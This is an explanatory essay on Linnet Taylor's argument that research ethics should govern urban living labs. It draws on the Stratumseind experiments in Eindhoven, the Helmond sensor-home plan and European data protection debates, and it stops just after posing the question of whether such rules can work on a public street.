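# Linnet Taylor's "Exploitation as innovation": research ethics when cities test technology on residents

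## What are urban living labs, and what does Taylor's article ask about them?

An urban living lab is a real place in a city where public bodies, companies, researchers and, in principle, residents develop and test products or services. It can be a single street or a whole district, and the products range from smart energy meters to coloured street lights meant to calm a crowd. Urban living labs became fashionable in the 2010s, largely because cities hoped they would bring useful inventions from the laboratory into daily life faster.

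Linnet Taylor (2021), in *Exploitation as innovation*, argued that some of these labs no longer do quite what their name suggests, and instead use data technology to find out how far companies can influence the public. She therefore argued that the rules of research ethics should apply to them. Research ethics, which developed around medicine, means the principles for treating people in research, together with the codes and committees that enforce them. Whether it should apply in a city depends partly on what a living lab promises residents and partly on whom the rules bind.

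### What a living lab promises

The term "urban living lab" has never had one fixed meaning. In *The Defining Characteristics of Urban Living Labs*, Steen and van Bueren (2017) reviewed the literature and found authors using it for a method, an environment, a system and a style of governing. Steen and van Bueren drew nine characteristics from the points on which most of those authors agreed, and sorted them by aim, activities, participants and context.

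A living lab aims to innovate and to produce knowledge that people elsewhere can reuse. An urban living lab also aims to make the city more sustainable. (Taken strictly, this would exclude projects to curb aggression on a nightlife street, such as the one on Stratumseind in Eindhoven, which is also called an urban living lab.) The partners must develop something new, so testing or installing a finished product does not count. They develop it with its users in rounds, using the users' feedback on each version to shape the next. Users, companies, public bodies and research institutions all take part, and all have some power over decisions. The work happens in the setting where people will eventually use the product.

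Joint development, or co-creation, is the demanding item here. Steen and van Bueren require that users have decision-making power throughout the process, so asking residents for their opinion is not enough. The literature they reviewed treats users as active partners and not as "passive consumers and receivers and subjects of R&D activities". People who promote living labs use similar language. The AMS Institute, an Amsterdam research institute that works with the city, universities, companies and citizens, offers in its handbook to create, test and scale up innovations "together with all relevant stakeholders". In Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *Residents happily participate if the data is useful to them*, the urban sociologist Sabrina Huizenga described conscious participation by citizens as the explicit aim, in contrast to older, top-down technology projects.

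Steen and van Bueren checked 90 sustainable innovation projects in the Amsterdam region against their list, and 12 passed. The other 78 all lacked development, co-creation or both. Users had some decision-making power in 51 projects, but in most of these they had a say in stages such as testing the product or putting it into use, and not in developing it. A project's name was a poor guide to whether it qualified. Three of the 14 projects with "living lab" in their name passed, as did two of another 14 with plain "lab" in their name and seven projects that used neither term.

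This was a quick, rough scan. A single researcher judged each project from published descriptions, so the figures reflect what projects wrote about themselves more than what happened in them. If anything, the figures probably overstate residents' involvement, since labs have good reason to advertise it. Hostility doesn't explain the result either, as both authors held posts at the AMS Institute. But the scan covered only one city and one kind of project, and the share of true living labs could well be different elsewhere.

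Of the projects in the scan that gave users no real say, two-thirds still focused on users. Some designed for end users without letting them decide anything. Others ran on data that users supplied, actively or passively, through smartphone apps, smart meters or small radio beacons. This second group bears directly on Taylor's subject, because a resident who supplies data but has no say looks less like a partner and more like what research ethics calls a human subject, a person whom a study observes or intervenes on. Steen and van Bueren did not pursue this point. They acknowledged that living labs raise questions of inclusiveness and democratic accountability, and called these highly relevant, but left them for others.

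### What research ethics requires, and of whom

Research ethics exists to protect the people in a study from harm, exploitation and disrespect. The essay *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* explains that this remains its purpose even when mistreating a few participants would benefit many others. City projects nearly always have a public benefit, such as safer streets, less waste or shorter queues. That benefit can justify running a study, but the researchers still have duties to the people in it.

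Most research ethics rules were written in response to scandals. The ethicist Alex John London called research ethics a "practical policy response to revelations of abuse" (quoted in Mollen's 2025 *Prototype Ethics*, a Delft dissertation on testing technology in everyday settings). Three documents have had the most influence.

- The Nuremberg Code of 1947 came out of the "Doctors Trial", in which American judges tried German physicians for experiments on prisoners. Its opening demand is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes it as a landmark, though one whose legal force was not well established.
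- The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the latest revision of a text that doctors' associations adopted in 1964 to protect people from unethical medical experiments. It demands that the search for knowledge never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant, and it covers research on identifiable data as well as on bodies.
- The Belmont Report of 1979 is the work of an American national commission, which Congress set up after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, where government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It asks researchers to respect persons, to do good and avoid harm, and to share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

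Principles this broad need to be turned into working rules. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning what it involves. *The Nuremberg Code* requires that the subject know the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, and be able to choose without force, fraud or deceit. In an ethics review, a committee independent of the people running the study examines the plan, normally before the work starts. The right to withdraw allows a subject to leave a study at any time without penalty. A patient joining a drug trial encounters all of this in the first half hour, when she receives a leaflet, signs a form and gets a telephone number to call if she changes her mind.

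Mollen distinguishes between whom a norm applies to morally and whom it can be enforced against. A norm such as informed consent may well apply morally to anybody who experiments on people, whoever employs them, but it can be enforced only against researchers within an institution's authority or a law's jurisdiction. Mollen's own position shows how narrow that can be. Delft's rules required Mollen to submit any study on human subjects for independent review, but not a dissertation written from books, and another university's rules did not apply to Mollen at all. Utrecht University's *Regulations* (2019) for its linguistics institute are typical in that they address the people who carry out or supervise research at that institute.

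The resulting boundary is rather odd. As Mollen (2024) points out in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, a scientist needs a committee's approval to interview people, but a journalist can ask the same people the same questions without it. The rules differ not only between research and other work but also within research. A company can run an experiment on thousands of customers, using the same methods as an academic, and face no comparable obligation. Public bodies can be in the same position. Mollen's example is the Dutch police, whose trials of crime-predicting software Amnesty International criticised in 2020 for going ahead without a comprehensive framework of regulation and oversight.

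In a living lab, all of these parties work on one project. The university researcher answers to an ethics committee, but the council official and the camera company's engineer generally do not, unless a contract or a particular law requires it. If no university takes part, there may be no ethics review at all. Like universities, cities and companies must follow European data protection law whenever they handle personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. But that law is mainly about what happens to information, while research ethics is about what researchers may do to people. An experiment with street lighting, for example, could affect everyone on the street without recording anyone's name.

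### Taylor and the question she asks

Taylor came to city experiments from development studies, the subject of her doctorate at the University of Sussex. After posts in Oxford and Amsterdam, she joined the law school at Tilburg University, in the same Dutch province as Eindhoven's living labs, in 2016. She became Professor of International Data Governance there in October 2021. She mainly studies data and social justice: how digital data represent people, who gains from that, and what would count as fair treatment.

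In April 2017, ahead of a lecture at Eindhoven's public library, Taylor gave an interview that IO+ published as *Towards a Smart Society*. She said that cities set up living labs through partnerships with companies, often for legitimate reasons such as safety, waste collection or traffic. The city gets cheaper and more efficient services in exchange for giving the companies access to public data. She was troubled that residents had little control over this exchange and that there was hardly any informed debate about it.

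Eindhoven already had a partial answer, which was to publish its living lab data for anyone to use. Taylor agreed that this increased transparency but said it "is not a solution", because data are worth more to a company that can exploit them than to an individual who can only look at them. She asked what citizens get if open data mainly help companies make money. She gave the example of the Dutch national railway, which had to pay the company that runs the travel card for data its own passengers generated. She gave Eindhoven and Amsterdam some credit for insisting on rules for collecting data in public space, and she welcomed Amsterdam's plan for a public register of sensors. Her general principle was that people in a smart city should not have to protect themselves from the data practices of companies or authorities.

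She also bluntly criticised privacy law, which in her account dealt with names, addresses and telephone numbers but barely covered the behaviour and personality that companies can infer from parking, shopping and browsing. That somewhat understated the law's scope, since a record of where an identifiable person parks is personal data too. But her complaint in 2017 was mostly about who profits from the data and who has a say, and she hardly discussed experiments on people.

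*Exploitation as innovation* (*Regional Studies*, December 2021, pp. 1902–1912, sometimes cited as 2020) examines how research ethics might help to govern experiments in urban living labs. In the abstract, Taylor writes that once labs run their experiments through data technologies, residents and researchers work together less, and the lab increasingly becomes a test of how companies can sway the public. She argues that research ethics rules should therefore apply, for one reason to do with who is being tested and another to do with what the results are for.

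Taylor also writes, in a sentence on page 1903 that Mollen quotes, that nobody had yet examined urban experimentation in a way that "takes seriously the issue of research on human subjects" and asks which norms, rules and boundaries would be appropriate. This slightly overstates the gap. Mollen credits the geographer Rob Kitchin with drawing attention in 2016 to people who become research subjects without their knowledge or consent, and there was already a sizeable literature on the politics of urban experiments. Taylor asked more specifically for work that would treat residents as human subjects and produce actual rules. Mollen, whose examining committee included Taylor, still considered such rules missing in 2025, and found scholars of border technology and of online experiments making much the same complaint about their own fields.

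Taylor has since widened the question beyond cities. *Whose guinea-pig are you?* (2023), the Institute for Advanced Study's announcement of a lecture she gave in Amsterdam, traces the problem to the medical origins of research ethics. A medical study has clear bounds, goals that the researchers set in advance, and a profession with standards of its own. Digital experiments often run continuously, in welfare offices, asylum procedures and humanitarian aid as well as in living labs. Taylor's current project, PublicLab, has a €2 million European grant. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aims to protect the subjects of mass digital experiments to the same degree as people in traditional ones. The International Institute of Social Studies' *Appointment of Professor Linnet Taylor as Chair in Global Digital Politics* announced that she would focus on PublicLab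 in a new post at Erasmus University, due to start in September 2026.

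## What was tested on people in Stratumseind and in Helmond?

Stratumseind is a street in the centre of Eindhoven with about 50 pubs, snack bars and clubs. Published figures for its length range from 250 to 400 metres. Security Delta, the Dutch security network, reported on its project page *Stratumseind* that the street had 15,000 visitors every weekend, aged between 14 and 30. It recommended the street for trying out safety measures because "nowhere else are so many test subjects present every week".

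The street was also known for fights. Tinus Kanters, the municipal official who led the living lab, told Amnesty International in 2019 that Eindhoven had about 800 nightlife incidents a year and that 95% of them happened there. Half were violent, counting insults as well as blows. The street's total works out to about 15 incidents a week, or one for every thousand visits. Antal Haans, an environmental psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), said in Cursor's *Light psychology in the wild* that this was no more than you would expect with so much nightlife in so small an area. Because the rate was so low, the researchers kept running short of incidents to study.

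### Who set up the lab, and what for

The fullest account is Maša Galič's Tilburg dissertation, *Surveillance and privacy in smart cities and living labs* (2019). Galič was one of the lab's sharpest critics, although she had ties to it. Tilburg University was a partner in the lab, and her research on its legal implications counted as part of the lab's work. Taylor sat on her examining committee.

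According to Galič, the city's motives were commercial as well as protective. Visitor numbers had fallen since about 2010, some bars had closed, and the city blamed crime and vandalism. In June 2013 it launched a programme called Stratumseind 2.0 with the police, bar owners, property owners and several brewers. They wanted to reduce vandalism and policing costs, but also to get visitors to stay longer and spend more, and to raise property values. The living lab, which officially ran from mid-2014 to mid-2018, was the main part of this programme. Its main research question was how external stimuli could escalate or calm people's behaviour on the street.

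Technology companies supplied most of the equipment and expertise for a symbolic fee, and the city and the province contributed some money. The companies expected to profit later. A representative of the IT company Atos said the plan was to sell cities around the world its system for detecting disorder, and an Eindhoven alderman said the main concern was to "open up Eindhoven as a laboratory for innovative companies". Galič concluded that the companies were the most powerful parties, because the lab could not have existed without them.

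Kanters told Amnesty International that Philips had hoped to collect and trade data on crowds, sound and walking patterns from the lamp posts, which conflicted with the city's data principles. The city had signed the contract before it wrote those principles, and the two sides were still negotiating in 2019.

### What the equipment recorded

Galič counted five video cameras and six sound sensors on or near the street, plus an unknown number of "sound cameras", which show where a noise comes from. By 2019 Kanters gave a total of about 32 sensors of all kinds. The journalist Saskia Naafs, in a 2018 Guardian article that Stare Into The Lights My Pretties reposted as *'Living laboratories'*, described lamp posts fitted with wifi trackers, cameras and 64 microphones. Vlassenrood (2018), who helped inventory data collection in the city centre for an exhibition, explained that the sound cameras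 use 64 tiny microphones. Naafs's description is therefore slightly misleading, since 64 seems to be the number of microphones inside a sound camera rather than the number of separate listening posts.

The account of the wifi trackers, which can follow people through their phones, needs a similar correction. Vlassenrood found several in 2017, all switched off because nobody had a satisfactory way to make the data anonymous. Two years later Kanters mentioned a single tracker, not yet active for the same reason. Trackers were installed in the street, but there is no good evidence that the lab ever drew results from them.

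Much of the other information came from outside sources. Vodafone supplied percentages showing where visitors lived, information that privacy law forbade the city to collect itself. The police sent weekly lists of incidents, brewers reported alcohol deliveries, and a car park reported how many cars were inside. The lab also kept a calendar of full moons and final exams. Kanters maintained that none of this was personal data, a legal claim that Galič and others dispute.

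Visitors learned almost nothing about it. Galič found that no sign stood on the street during the projects she studied. There was still none in 2019, although Kanters agreed there should be one and said a design was ready. He pointed instead to an online register of sensors, which few people would check before a night out, and said the city had entered every camera and its function there. But Figueiredo and Agyin, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, reported that no public body or company had filled in the register a year after its launch. One of these accounts must be wrong, unless the city made its entries between the two.

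### CityPulse: predicting trouble

CityPulse ran from 2015 to the end of 2017 and aimed to warn the police of disorder before it broke out. The partners included Atos (with funding from IBM), Intel, the city, the police and two local technology firms. The software looked for anomalies in data from cameras, sound sensors, weather instruments and tweets about the street. When it found one, it checked the other sources. If they supported the finding, it could alert the regional police control room after a human operator approved the message. The partners planned to remove the operator eventually but never did.

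Kanters explained how the lab detected fights to the trade magazine Security Management in about 2018. The cameras turned people into dots on a map, and the dots of people fighting move around one another in a recognisable pattern. The dots of a cheerful stag party move in the same way, so the lab also analysed the volume, pitch and strain of voices to tell the two apart.

Galič learned from the partners that the system could detect a fight in progress but could not predict or prevent one, partly because too few fights had occurred during its development. The tweets were useless because there were hardly any and the software classed most as neutral. She noted that an officer watching a camera feed can also spot a fight, and questioned whether a street with so few fights needed this much surveillance.

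Her first point is less damaging than it looks, because reliable automatic alerts would have been useful. Officers had ten screens to watch, and Kanters wanted help to reach a victim within three seconds instead of fifteen. But the alerts were unreliable. In 2018 Kanters expected that 80% of them would soon be correct, and in 2019 the sound sensor was still confusing stag parties with brawls. The city had meanwhile halved the police team on Thursday nights. Kanters called this a budget cut that the technology had made possible, but a system with these results was a weak basis for it.

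### De-escalate: changing the light

CityPulse mostly watched people, but De-escalate, which ran from 2014 to 2018, tried to change what they did and is the clearest case of an experiment on the public. It used nudging, which means steering people's behaviour by changing their surroundings, without forbidding or ordering anything. TU/e and Philips led the project and the Dutch research council NWO funded it, according to TU/e's *De-Escalate on BBC World Service*. The other partners included the city, local bars and a mental health institution, and the researchers planned to test the lighting in a psychiatric care facility as well as on the street. A jury honoured the project as the year's most innovative contribution to public safety when it had barely begun, according to Cursor's *Eindhoven De-escalate project wins national safety prize* (2014).

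The researchers started from two psychological ideas. The first is that dim, warm light tends to make people less aroused, and slowly pulsing orange light can relax their breathing. The second is that bright, directed light makes people feel visible, which may prompt them to control themselves. One idea favors dim light and the other bright light, so it was not obvious which to use on the street. The police had always asked for bright white light at the hour when most fights occurred, but Kanters told Amnesty International that research had shown that this light encourages aggression.

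The team replaced the street lighting with LEDs whose colour and brightness it could adjust from a control room in the old courthouse. To measure the effect, Indre Kalinauskaite, whose dissertation *Atmosphere ON / aggression OFF* (2018) came out of the project, watched the crowd several nights a week during two six-month periods. As she recounts in Cursor's *Home Stretch*, having observers answer a fixed list of questions about the mood of the street worked better than counting specific behaviours or giving visitors questionnaires, neither of which captured the atmosphere well. The observers' answers were consistent and correctly showed that the worst time of night was around one in the morning. Students also asked visitors to look at pictures on a tablet, imagine themselves as the main character and describe their feelings.

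When the team varied the colour of the lamps, observers reported a better mood under slightly warmer light. Kalinauskaite admitted that this was not rock-solid evidence. The observers rated atmosphere, not violence, and from the street they could presumably see which light was on, which may have affected their ratings. In 2017 Kanters said that the light had not influenced the atmosphere in practice, at least not measurably, and that incidents had fallen but so had the number of visitors. Figueiredo and Agyin wrote that the lab abandoned the experiment as inconclusive after a few months. Yet in 2019 Kanters described the lamps as orange and somewhat dimmed, so the city seems to have kept the treatment after the trial failed to show that it worked.

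Galič complained that the public could not see any concrete results and that the project's website had disappeared by November 2018. This is a little unfair to the academics, who had published part of the fieldwork in April as *Atmosphere in an urban nightlife setting* (2018) and Kalinauskaite's dissertation in September, though visitors would not hear about the project from either. She also worried that the lights could serve the opposite purpose. The city's policy documents mentioned livening up the street when it was too sleepy, and livelier visitors might drink more. She did not claim that the lab had done this.

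De-escalate was a university project, so a university ethics board may well have reviewed it. There is no record of a review in Cursor's reports, on TU/e's project page *DE-ESCALATE*, in the abstract of the journal article or in Galič's description of the project. But campus news and abstracts rarely mention ethics reviews, so this is weak evidence that none took place. The lab as a whole probably had no ethics committee, since Kanters was still calling for one in 2019, modelled on those in medicine. Even if TU/e did review the lighting study, that would not have protected the people whom CityPulse was analysing on the same street.

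### Trillion: residents as sensors

Trillion was a European project to develop an app for citizens to report crimes and suspicious behaviour to the police. The EU funded it through its Horizon 2020 research programme. The partners were technology companies (again including Atos), universities, and municipalities and police forces from several countries. Galič found no citizens' groups among them, although the project described itself as citizen-centred.

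The app used each user's own phone as the sensor. Users chose a type of incident, described it and could attach photographs, video or sound. The app then alerted every other user nearby. Users could report anonymously but had to register with a name and contact details. In April and May 2018, 300 people in Eindhoven tested the app by sending invented reports. They knew they were in a test, unlike the crowd under the coloured lamps.

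Some of their reports were about graffiti or noise. One was only about people drinking beer, and another described people as talking and laughing loudly, probably after too much beer. Galič feared that in real use the app would draw police attention to people who were just socialising. She also thought it would appeal mostly to people who already trusted the police, often white Dutch citizens, some of whom might use it against minorities. That is plausible, but a test with made-up incidents could hardly confirm it. The partners classified most of the project's reports as confidential, and its results never became public.

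### The smell of oranges, and the end of the lab

The best-known experiment on Stratumseind, a plan to calm people with the scent of oranges, may never have taken place. Kanters had learned from research in Rotterdam's police cells that the scent has this effect, and he wanted to spread it along the street. In an early interview, Security Management's *Living Lab Stratumseind leefbaar attractief en veilig*, he said there was no money for the equipment yet. By about 2018 he had chosen smoke machines, and a first test was planned for April. He intended to count the people and the fights while the scent was spreading.

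Figueiredo and Agyin wrote that a test did follow, but they relied on a newspaper article from December 2017, which was probably published too early to report on the test. In 2019 Amnesty International described the scent device as still in development. No results have surfaced, so it is safest to treat the orange scent as a plan.

After about four years, Kanters judged that fights had decreased and visitors felt safer, though he added that there were also fewer visitors. He had come to think that the lab was too freewheeling in its early days, and told Amnesty that "we felt like cowboys in the beginning".

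The city then planned to extend the approach to the whole centre under the name City Lab. In CLICKNL's *City Lab Eindhoven*, Kanters asked, sensibly but rather late, whether people actually wanted the new technologies, and said that a sounding board of about 40 citizens was far too small. There is little record of what happened later. In or after 2024, the campaign group Privacy First described the lab in *Smart street lighting, is it privacy-friendly?* as a project that had run until roughly 2019, and by 2026 Security Delta listed it as closed. Neither says whether anyone removed the sensors.

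### Helmond: a hundred homes full of sensors

In nearby Helmond, the experiment would have collected data inside people's homes. Brainport Smart District is a planned neighbourhood of about 1,500 houses, which its developers intended as a living lab. In spring 2019 the city and UNSense, a sister company of the architects UNStudio, announced a project for 100 of these homes. Sensors could record almost anything residents did, from their use of the fridge to the contents of the toilet. UNSense wanted to find out whether exchanging such data for services would improve residents' lives.

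The press understood this as an offer of housing in return for data. DataEthics' *How A 'Smart' Dutch Neighbourhood Went From 'Pay Your Rent With Data'* (2020) cites a newspaper headline offering life without housing costs to anyone willing to share their bedroom secrets, while a technology site described a discount on rent. A politician questioned the interior minister, who welcomed the experiment as long as it complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since May 2018.

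The bad publicity caused doubts within the project, and UNSense carried out a feasibility study, which it published in December 2019. The people involved told DataEthics that there would be no rent discount. Each resident would instead manage a digital identity and choose whether to share data with one company, several companies or the neighbours. Peter Portheine, the district's director, likewise promised in Computer Weekly's *Smart technology will transform Dutch neighbourhood* that residents would decide whether to join an experiment. This was a real improvement on Stratumseind, where nobody asked people if they wanted to take part. But it was a smaller improvement than it sounded, because residents might still lower their living costs by sharing data, and people who badly need a house may not feel free to refuse.

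DataEthics was not persuaded. The study devoted 23 of its 90 pages to the law and mentioned ethical feasibility once. It proposed an independent five-person ethics board that would meet four times a year and consider dilemmas as they arose, so the board would not decide whether the project should start. Residents would have little say in the design either, since a foundation would select the companies and residents would then answer yes or no. It was also unclear how the project would treat their children or visiting friends. UNSense said it would exclude outsiders as far as possible and immediately anonymise any data about them. In February 2020 the project was still in development and had no residents yet.

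## Why does Taylor say that research ethics should apply?

Taylor discusses the Helmond plan in *Exploitation as innovation*, but her argument covers public streets as well as homes. Taylor sets it out in the abstract with two premises:

- The experiments do not aim to test technology using people. They aim to test people using technology.
- Their explicit purpose is to learn how the population outside the lab "can be influenced and manipulated", which makes them political.

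Taylor concludes that research ethics rules should apply when cities test technology on residents. This follows only if people deserve the same protection no matter who experiments on them, an assumption she does not state in the abstract.

Mollen later defended that step by looking for a difference that would justify stricter rules for academics than for companies and public bodies. Harm, setting and goal are easy to dismiss, since an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, company and university researchers work on the same streets, and both may seek profit or public benefit. Professional role is harder to dismiss because scientists have accepted duties to their subjects that engineers and council officials have not, and Mollen admitted that this part of the argument remained somewhat inconclusive. But it would be strange for people to lose protection because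 the profession experimenting on them had never agreed to protect them.

### Testing people with technology

Taylor claims that living labs have moved from testing technology to testing how people respond to it. Engineers who hang a microphone over a street to see if it detects shouting are testing the microphone, so actors or recordings would do nearly as well as passers-by. But if engineers change the colour of the street lights to see if the crowd calms down, nothing can stand in for the crowd, because they already know that the lamps work and are studying how the crowd reacts.

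Stratumseind's promoters more or less agreed that the public were test subjects. Security Delta praised its supply of test subjects, and CLICKNL described a lab "with the nightlife public as part of the experiment". But this is promotional language, so it is weak evidence of how the researchers designed their studies.

In practice, many trials test technology and study people at the same time. De-escalate tested adjustable lamps and how the crowd responded to them. CityPulse tested microphones, but its developers also had to learn how people move and sound when they fight before any software could recognise a fight.

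A bigger difficulty is that research ethics never depended on the distinction between testing a product and testing people. A drug trial tests a product using people, and it is the standard case for informed consent and ethics review. So a lab cannot avoid ethics rules by showing that it only tests equipment, and Taylor does not need to prove that every lab has switched to testing people. The distinction does help her answer the labs' usual defence, that residents are partners in developing a product, because people are not developing anything when their reactions are the result being measured.

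Mollen's distinction between observing and experimenting is more useful for deciding how much protection people need. Researchers who measure a crowd's density from location data are observing, but if they test how different phrases on digital billboards affect that density, they are intervening and are responsible for whatever results. The line is not sharp, because an ethnographer's mere presence can change how people behave, so Mollen suggests going by the researchers' intentions when it is unclear. By that test, De-escalate was an experiment, and CityPulse was mostly observation until police were sent in response to an alert.

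Caprotti and Cowley asked who the subjects are before Taylor did. Their *Interrogating urban experiments*, which appeared online in 2016, listed seven aspects of urban experiments that needed critical attention, including the definition of "experimental subjects", "dark" experiments and the talk of crisis that surrounds such projects. Taylor added that residents who count as subjects should have the protections of research ethics.

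### Influencing people outside the lab

Taylor's other premise is that an experiment on one street matters even to people who may never go there, if somebody intends to use the results elsewhere. Both the city and Atos intended to do this with the results from Stratumseind.

Sebastian Pfotenhauer and colleagues examined this ambition in *The politics of scaling* (2022), with living labs as one of their cases. They argued that a preoccupation with scaling up affects how people diagnose social problems and shifts political and economic power. From this point of view, a lighting system that any city can install is more attractive than an agreement among the bar owners of a single street. By the time the product reaches another city, its designers have already decided which behaviour counts as a problem and what to do about it. Residents there can only accept or reject the product, and they may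 not be asked.

Wanting results that apply elsewhere cannot be objectionable in itself. Vaccine trials have the same aim, and Steen and van Bueren list reusable knowledge as a defining characteristic of any living lab. The political element has to come from what the results are for. Cities and companies learn from a lighting trial how to change the behaviour of people who will probably not notice, whereas doctors learn from a vaccine trial how to protect patients, who can usually still refuse the vaccine.

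Influence is also not always sinister. Councils have long used lighting, benches and road layouts to affect how people behave, and few people would object to a street design that reduces injuries. "Manipulated" is a much stronger word than "influenced". The Stratumseind lab's main research question, how external stimuli could escalate or calm behaviour, supports "influenced". Whether "manipulated" is justified depends on further facts, such as whether people could notice the influence and would mind if they knew. There was no sign on the street, so most visitors had no chance to object.

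It is less clear that research ethics is the right tool for a political problem, because it protects the people in a study, and the residents of the next city are not in it. Even a fully informed volunteer on Stratumseind could not consent on their behalf. Mollen discusses several attempts by scholars of political experiments to deal with this. McDermott and Hatemi proposed adding a principle of "respect for societies", and Whitfield argued that an experiment can wrong a group by undermining its capacity to make its own decisions. Mollen doubts that respect for societies adds much, because nobody has explained what would satisfy it or how it differs from respecting each person in the society.

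Taylor herself claims only that research ethics can give "some leverage" over the political character of these experiments. That seems right, because a committee that examined the plan beforehand could at least ask who wanted the results and why.

### What "exploitation" means, and who gains

Taylor does not define exploitation in the abstract. The passages that other scholars quote suggest she means it in the ordinary sense of taking unfair advantage of people in a weak position. She writes that the subjects of technology experiments run by companies are "disempowered with respect to knowledge, understanding and agency". Roughly, they do not know about the experiment, would struggle to understand it if they did, and can do little about it.

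Mollen (2023), in *Moving out of the Human Vivarium*, uses another of Taylor's phrases, "already on the receiving end of power asymmetries", to describe who would move into an experimental home. Mollen expects students, renters and other people who would find a low rent hard to resist. This description fits Helmond better than Stratumseind. The visitors to Stratumseind mainly lacked information, and there is no sign that they were especially poor or dependent.

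The companies had the most to gain from the lab, and the city hoped to profit too. The lab could have exploited visitors even if it also gave them a safer night out. An employer who underpays a desperate worker takes unfair advantage, even though the worker is better off than with no job. The charge of exploitation concerns the terms on which the lab used people, and those were the same whether or not the products worked, so it makes little difference that CityPulse and De-escalate ended with so little to sell.

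Taylor argues that research ethics would help because it gives subjects "avenues of resistance" against more powerful researchers, such as refusing consent or leaving the study. A visitor who dislikes the lights on Stratumseind can go home, but she would avoid any other unpleasant street the same way, and going home does not tell the researchers that she objects.

### Why data protection law does not settle the matter

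If Kanters was right that the lab handled no personal data, the GDPR did not apply. Nolan, in a thesis on the place of the individual in EU data protection law, explains that whether the GDPR applies depends on the individual. But an operator can try to steer a crowd without identifying any individual in it, for example by making the lamps warmer when sensors report only that the street is loud and full.

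Galič and Gellert (2021), in *Data protection law beyond identifiability*, call the lab's method atmospheric profiling. The lab assessed the street as a whole, including the surroundings, the people and their interactions, and tried to change the atmosphere, rather than building profiles of persons or groups. Galič and Gellert concluded that it was highly uncertain whether such a lab processed personal data, but that it still put many rights and freedoms at risk. Galič had already concluded in *Surveillance, privacy and public space in the Stratumseind Living Lab* (2019) that an adequate response has to go beyond data protection law.

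Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, used the same street to argue nearly the opposite, that even the readings from its weather station were personal data. The argument starts from an opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection. According to the opinion, information can relate to a person in any of three ways:

- by content, if it is about that person;
- by purpose, if someone is likely to use it to evaluate, treat or influence an individual;
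- by result, if its use is likely to affect a person's rights or interests, even slightly.

The rainfall data was not about any person, but it related to the visitors by purpose, because the lab stored it in a database with sound, video and other data, and the partners were likely to use that database to assess and influence visitors' behaviour. It also related to them by result, because the analysis could affect them in ways that no partner intended. Purtova also thought the visitors were identifiable, because a partner in the lab could combine the weather data with video footage, voice recordings or wifi tracking, and because a project against crime implies that somebody wants to identify the offenders.

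Purtova admitted that the example might seem provocative, and it has weak points. The lab apparently never used its wifi trackers. Police who identify a man throwing punches do not also identify the thousands of people around him. The Working Party's opinion was not binding, and it refers to influencing "an individual". Purtova and Galič mainly disagree about whether changing the light for a whole street influences an individual. A reply to Purtova, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023), argues that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless.

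Despite their differences, both scholars thought that existing law would not be enough for cities full of sensors. Purtova welcomed the broad reading for the time being, but warned that if everything becomes personal data, nobody will be able to meet the GDPR's demands. In the long term, Purtova wanted to drop the distinction between personal and other data and let all data processing trigger some protection, which lawmakers would have to make scalable.

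Galič describes sensors in Enschede, another Dutch city, that registered the unique numbers of smartphones to find out how often people visited and which routes they took. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Enschede €600,000 for wifi tracking in the city centre. The city had wanted to count visitors, but the authority found that the stored codes could be used to follow a phone over time and work out where its owner lived or worked. Enschede contested the fine.

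In *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. It depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people behind the codes. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The agency could still identify the commenters, so the data remained personal for it, and it had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments.

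The case concerned the rules for EU bodies, but these define personal data as the GDPR does. In a living lab, a city with access to camera footage might therefore be handling personal data while the company that analyses a coded version of it is not. This weakens Purtova's argument, which relied on some partner being able to identify visitors even if the weather station's operator could not.

Taylor's argument does not depend on who is right about this. Even if the GDPR covered every reading the lab took, it would not require an independent committee to consider whether anyone should test lights on a crowd without its knowledge.

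### Who answers for the experiment

If something goes wrong in a living lab, it may be hard to say who is responsible. For *Experimenting with collaboration in the Smart City*, Voorwinden, van Bueren and Verhoef (2023) held twelve interviews with people working in four Amsterdam labs and studied the labs' agreements and internal documents. One lab worked from a short action plan, while another belonged to a consortium of thirty partners with an elaborate contract.

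The lab closest to Stratumseind was a publicly accessible site where companies tested products such as autonomous vehicles and crowd sensors. Its partnership agreement did not cover liability or data access. The partners appeared to disagree about who would be responsible for any accident, and neither wanted to bear all the risk. Citizens were not explicitly involved in any of the four partnerships. Data protection seems to have played no important part in how the partners organised themselves.

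The city had a conflict of interest because it was the obvious body to look after residents but also had a stake in the labs. Amsterdam initiated two of them and remained a partner in both, and it supported the others less directly. It also issued the permits and enforced the safety rules. The interviewees relied on it to protect the public interest, but complained when its rules delayed them. At the test site, the partners preferred the city's bylaws to their own house rules so that the city would enforce the rules. The conflict was sharper on Stratumseind, where a municipal official led the lab and the city had an economic interest in its success.

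All four labs involved the AMS Institute, to which two of the three authors belonged, and most of the interviewees were practitioners, so the study offers little evidence of how residents or officials saw the labs. The labs worked mainly on energy and buildings, and very little on behaviour. Still, partners who cannot agree on who is liable if an installation falls on someone are unlikely to have agreed on who is responsible for the effects of a nudge.

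Partnerships can also make it easy to avoid ethics review where it does exist. Mollen gives the example of a study of emotional contagion published in 2014. Facebook changed the number of positive or negative posts in some users' feeds, without telling them, to see if this affected what they wrote. Researchers at Cornell University worked with the data, but Cornell's review board decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had collected the data before the university became involved.

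Mollen does not suggest that the Cornell researchers planned it this way, but the partners in a living lab could do so deliberately. The company would change the lights and record the crowd, and the university would receive a finished dataset. Taylor's proposal would prevent this only if the rules applied to the experiment itself, whoever employs the people running it.

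## Can research ethics rules work on a public street?

Suppose Eindhoven had accepted Taylor's proposal before De-escalate began, and had told the university, Philips and its own officials to follow the same rules as a hospital running a drug trial. Some of those rules would have worked quite well, but others would have made De-escalate impossible.

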